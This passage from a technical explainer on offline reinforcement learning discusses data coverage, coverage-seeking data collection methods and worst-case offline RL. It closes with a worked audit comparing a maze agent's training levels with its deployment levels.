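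In some domains the count matters more than the quality of the logged behaviour. In *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality*, van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang (2025) trained an offline agent to schedule factory jobs. Data from a random scheduler led to better policies than data from stronger methods such as genetic algorithms. They attribute this to two features of scheduling. Every step has a reward that exactly matches the final goal, and every schedule has the same number of steps, however bad it is. But in robotics and video games, random behaviour often ends in early failure, and random data is usually the weakest.

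A count of state-action pairs doesn't measure how often each pair occurs. Log A contains all four pairs of the forked maze, so its count is as high as possible, but the cheese policy's coefficient in deployment is 1,000. Like a count of levels, a count of pairs also gives every new item equal weight, so it rises with every new maze even if the cheese is always in the corner.

In continuous spaces almost every record is unique, so a designer must decide which records are similar enough to count as the same. *SAMG* (2024) does this for simulated robots by compressing states and actions into fewer dimensions and grouping them into clusters. It counts a cluster as covered if it contains more than 50 samples from a dataset. A different compression, number of clusters or threshold could give a different coverage figure for the same data.

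### Collecting data for coverage

Instead of measuring coverage afterwards, a designer can collect data with coverage as the goal. Gu, Mitra and Javidi (2026), in *From Relative Entropy to Minimax*, start with a target weight q(s, a) for each state-action pair and compare it with the pair's share of the data, μ(s, a). Their method rewards the agent for visiting a pair by

(q(s, a) / μ(s, a))^ρ

In each round, the algorithm finds the policy that collects the most of this reward, runs it for a while and updates μ. Pairs with too little data have a large ratio, so the algorithm visits them more often. A larger ρ makes the method favour the worst-covered pairs more strongly. Setting ρ = 1 minimises the KL divergence between the target and the data, setting ρ = 2 minimises an average ratio, and letting ρ go to infinity minimises the maximum ratio.

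If the agent could divide its time freely, these would all give μ = q. They differ when the environment restricts what the agent can do. Suppose a mouse should spend equal time in three rooms but has only two routes. On one, it spends half its time in the first room and half in the second. On the other, it spends 90 per cent of its time in the first room and 10 per cent in the third.

| ρ | Share of time on the route to the second room | Largest ratio |
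|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 5.9 |
| 2 | 31% | 4.8 |
| Very large | 17% | 4.0 |

The third room is hard to reach, and the mouse goes there more often when ρ is larger. Gu and colleagues prove that the gap between the data's coverage and the best achievable coverage shrinks as one over the cube root of the number of steps, so halving the gap takes about eight times as many steps. Their algorithm assumes the transition rules are known, and they report no experiments.

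*Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to spread its time over the environment before it has any reward. With a finite number of states, its method, ROVER, minimises the sum of squared occupancies, which is smallest when the agent spends equal time in every state. For images and other large inputs, ROVER learns a measure of similarity and penalises time spent in similar states.

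They tested the method in a U-shaped maze with continuous positions. After 250,000 training steps, they ran each policy 50 times and recorded the percentage of the maze's cells it visited.

| Method | Cells visited, learning from images | Cells visited, learning from position and velocity |
|---|---|---|
| ROVER | 81% | 83% |
| Random actions | 76% | 76% |
| Best of five other exploration methods | 65% | 82% |

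The other five methods all did worse than random actions when they learned from images, and four did worse when they learned from position and velocity. Many had found new areas during training but ended with policies that stayed in one region. ROVER's lead over random actions was smaller than the random policy's standard deviation between runs, which was 12 points. The gain was clearer in two gridworlds, where the trained policy could cover every state again with about a tenth of the samples needed to explore from scratch. Pratticò and colleagues limited the study to simple environments with discrete actions.

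A small sum of squares doesn't guarantee a small concentrability coefficient. With 100 states, even coverage gives a sum of 0.01. If the agent never visits one state and spreads its time evenly over the other 99, the sum rises only to 0.0101, but the coefficient of any policy that visits that state is infinite.

These methods also can't move the cheese, because they control only the agent's actions. A designer who controls the generator could treat the choice of level as an extra action at the start of each episode. The target weights would then have to include levels with the cheese elsewhere.

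### When the data cover no optimal policy

Better data are sometimes unavailable. Miyaguchi (2024) points out in *Worst-Case Offline Reinforcement Learning with Arbitrary Data Support* that even small restrictions can leave no policy with full coverage. For example, if every logged run lasts 20 steps and the agent must act for 21, the log has no data on the 21st step, so no policy is fully covered.

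Miyaguchi therefore changes the standard of success to a policy's worst-case value, which is its lowest return in any environment that would have produced the same distribution of data. If rewards are between 0 and 1, this equals the policy's return in one modified environment. In that environment, taking an action that the data never include for the current state moves the agent to an end state with zero reward. A policy's worst-case value is never higher than its true value, and the two are equal if the policy stays within the data.

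With suitable candidate functions, Miyaguchi's method comes within ε of the best worst-case value using a number of records proportional to 1/ε², compared with 1/ε⁶ for Zhan and colleagues' earlier method. If the data cover an optimal policy, the ordinary regret is also at most ε.

The guarantee assumes nothing about coverage, but the number of records it requires grows with the square of a coefficient that compares visits in the modified environment with the data. Miyaguchi shows that this coefficient is always finite in a finite environment. It can still be large, and is about half a million for a log of random turns in the maze with 20 forks. In continuous spaces, it may be infinite.

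A policy can also meet the new standard and still perform badly. If the log contains only mazes with the cheese in the corner, every deployment maze with the cheese elsewhere leads straight to the end state. All policies then have a worst-case value of 0 on those mazes, so a mouse that goes to the corner is as good as any other by the new standard. It still incurs a loss by the ordinary standard. *On Instance-Dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) shows that when the data don't support any optimal policy, a learner can't avoid a constant loss, which comes from the rewards that an optimal policy would collect outside the data. For log B, this loss is 0.01 under the training mix and 1 in deployment.

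### An audit of the mouse's levels

Suppose a designer has 20,000 levels from the training generator and 200 records of mazes from the place where the mouse will work. The designer wants a deployment regret of at most 0.05. The designer first chooses events that could affect the mouse's success, then counts them in both samples.

| Event | Training levels | Deployment levels | Ratio of shares |
|---|---|---|---|
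| Cheese in the corner | 19,800 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheese by the far wall | 40 | 80 | 200 |
| Cheese anywhere else | 160 | 120 | 75 |

With only two events, "in the corner" and "away from the corner", the largest ratio would have been 100. Splitting the distinguishing levels raises it to 200, because training under-represents one kind even more than the group as a whole.

For the transfer bound to guarantee a deployment regret of at most 0.05, the training regret must be at most 0.05/200, or 0.00025. This assumes that levels within each event occur in the same proportions in training and deployment. The limit allows five complete failures in 20,000 training levels. If all five were among the 40 levels with cheese by the far wall, the mouse would fail on an eighth of such levels. Because these levels make up 40 per cent of deployment, the deployment regret would be exactly 0.05.

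The counts are uncertain, especially the 40. If the designer takes the lower end of a 95 per cent confidence interval for the training share and the upper end for the deployment share, the ratio rises to about 330 and the permitted training regret falls to about 0.00015. (If the generator has an explicit setting for the position of the cheese, the designer can read the training share from the code and remove that source of error.)

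The designer would need about 12,000 randomly drawn training levels without a failure to confirm even the target of 0.00025 with 95 per cent confidence. Testing each event separately takes far fewer levels. If the mouse succeeds on all 60 levels with cheese by the far wall and all 60 with cheese anywhere else, the designer can be 95 per cent confident for each event that the failure rate is below 5 per cent.

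The designer can also use the table to change the training mix. If each of the three events made up a third of training, the largest ratio would be 0.6/0.333, or 1.8, and a training regret of 0.028 would be low enough.

All these figures depend on the choice of events. Suppose the cheese is always yellow in training but white in a tenth of the deployment mazes. The table would look the same, but splitting it by colour would make the largest ratio infinite. The designer can't split it by every feature, because 50 features with two values each would create about 10¹⁵ events, nearly all of them empty in any sample. The designer therefore has to decide which features might matter to the mouse, which is nearly as hard as listing the proxies it might learn.
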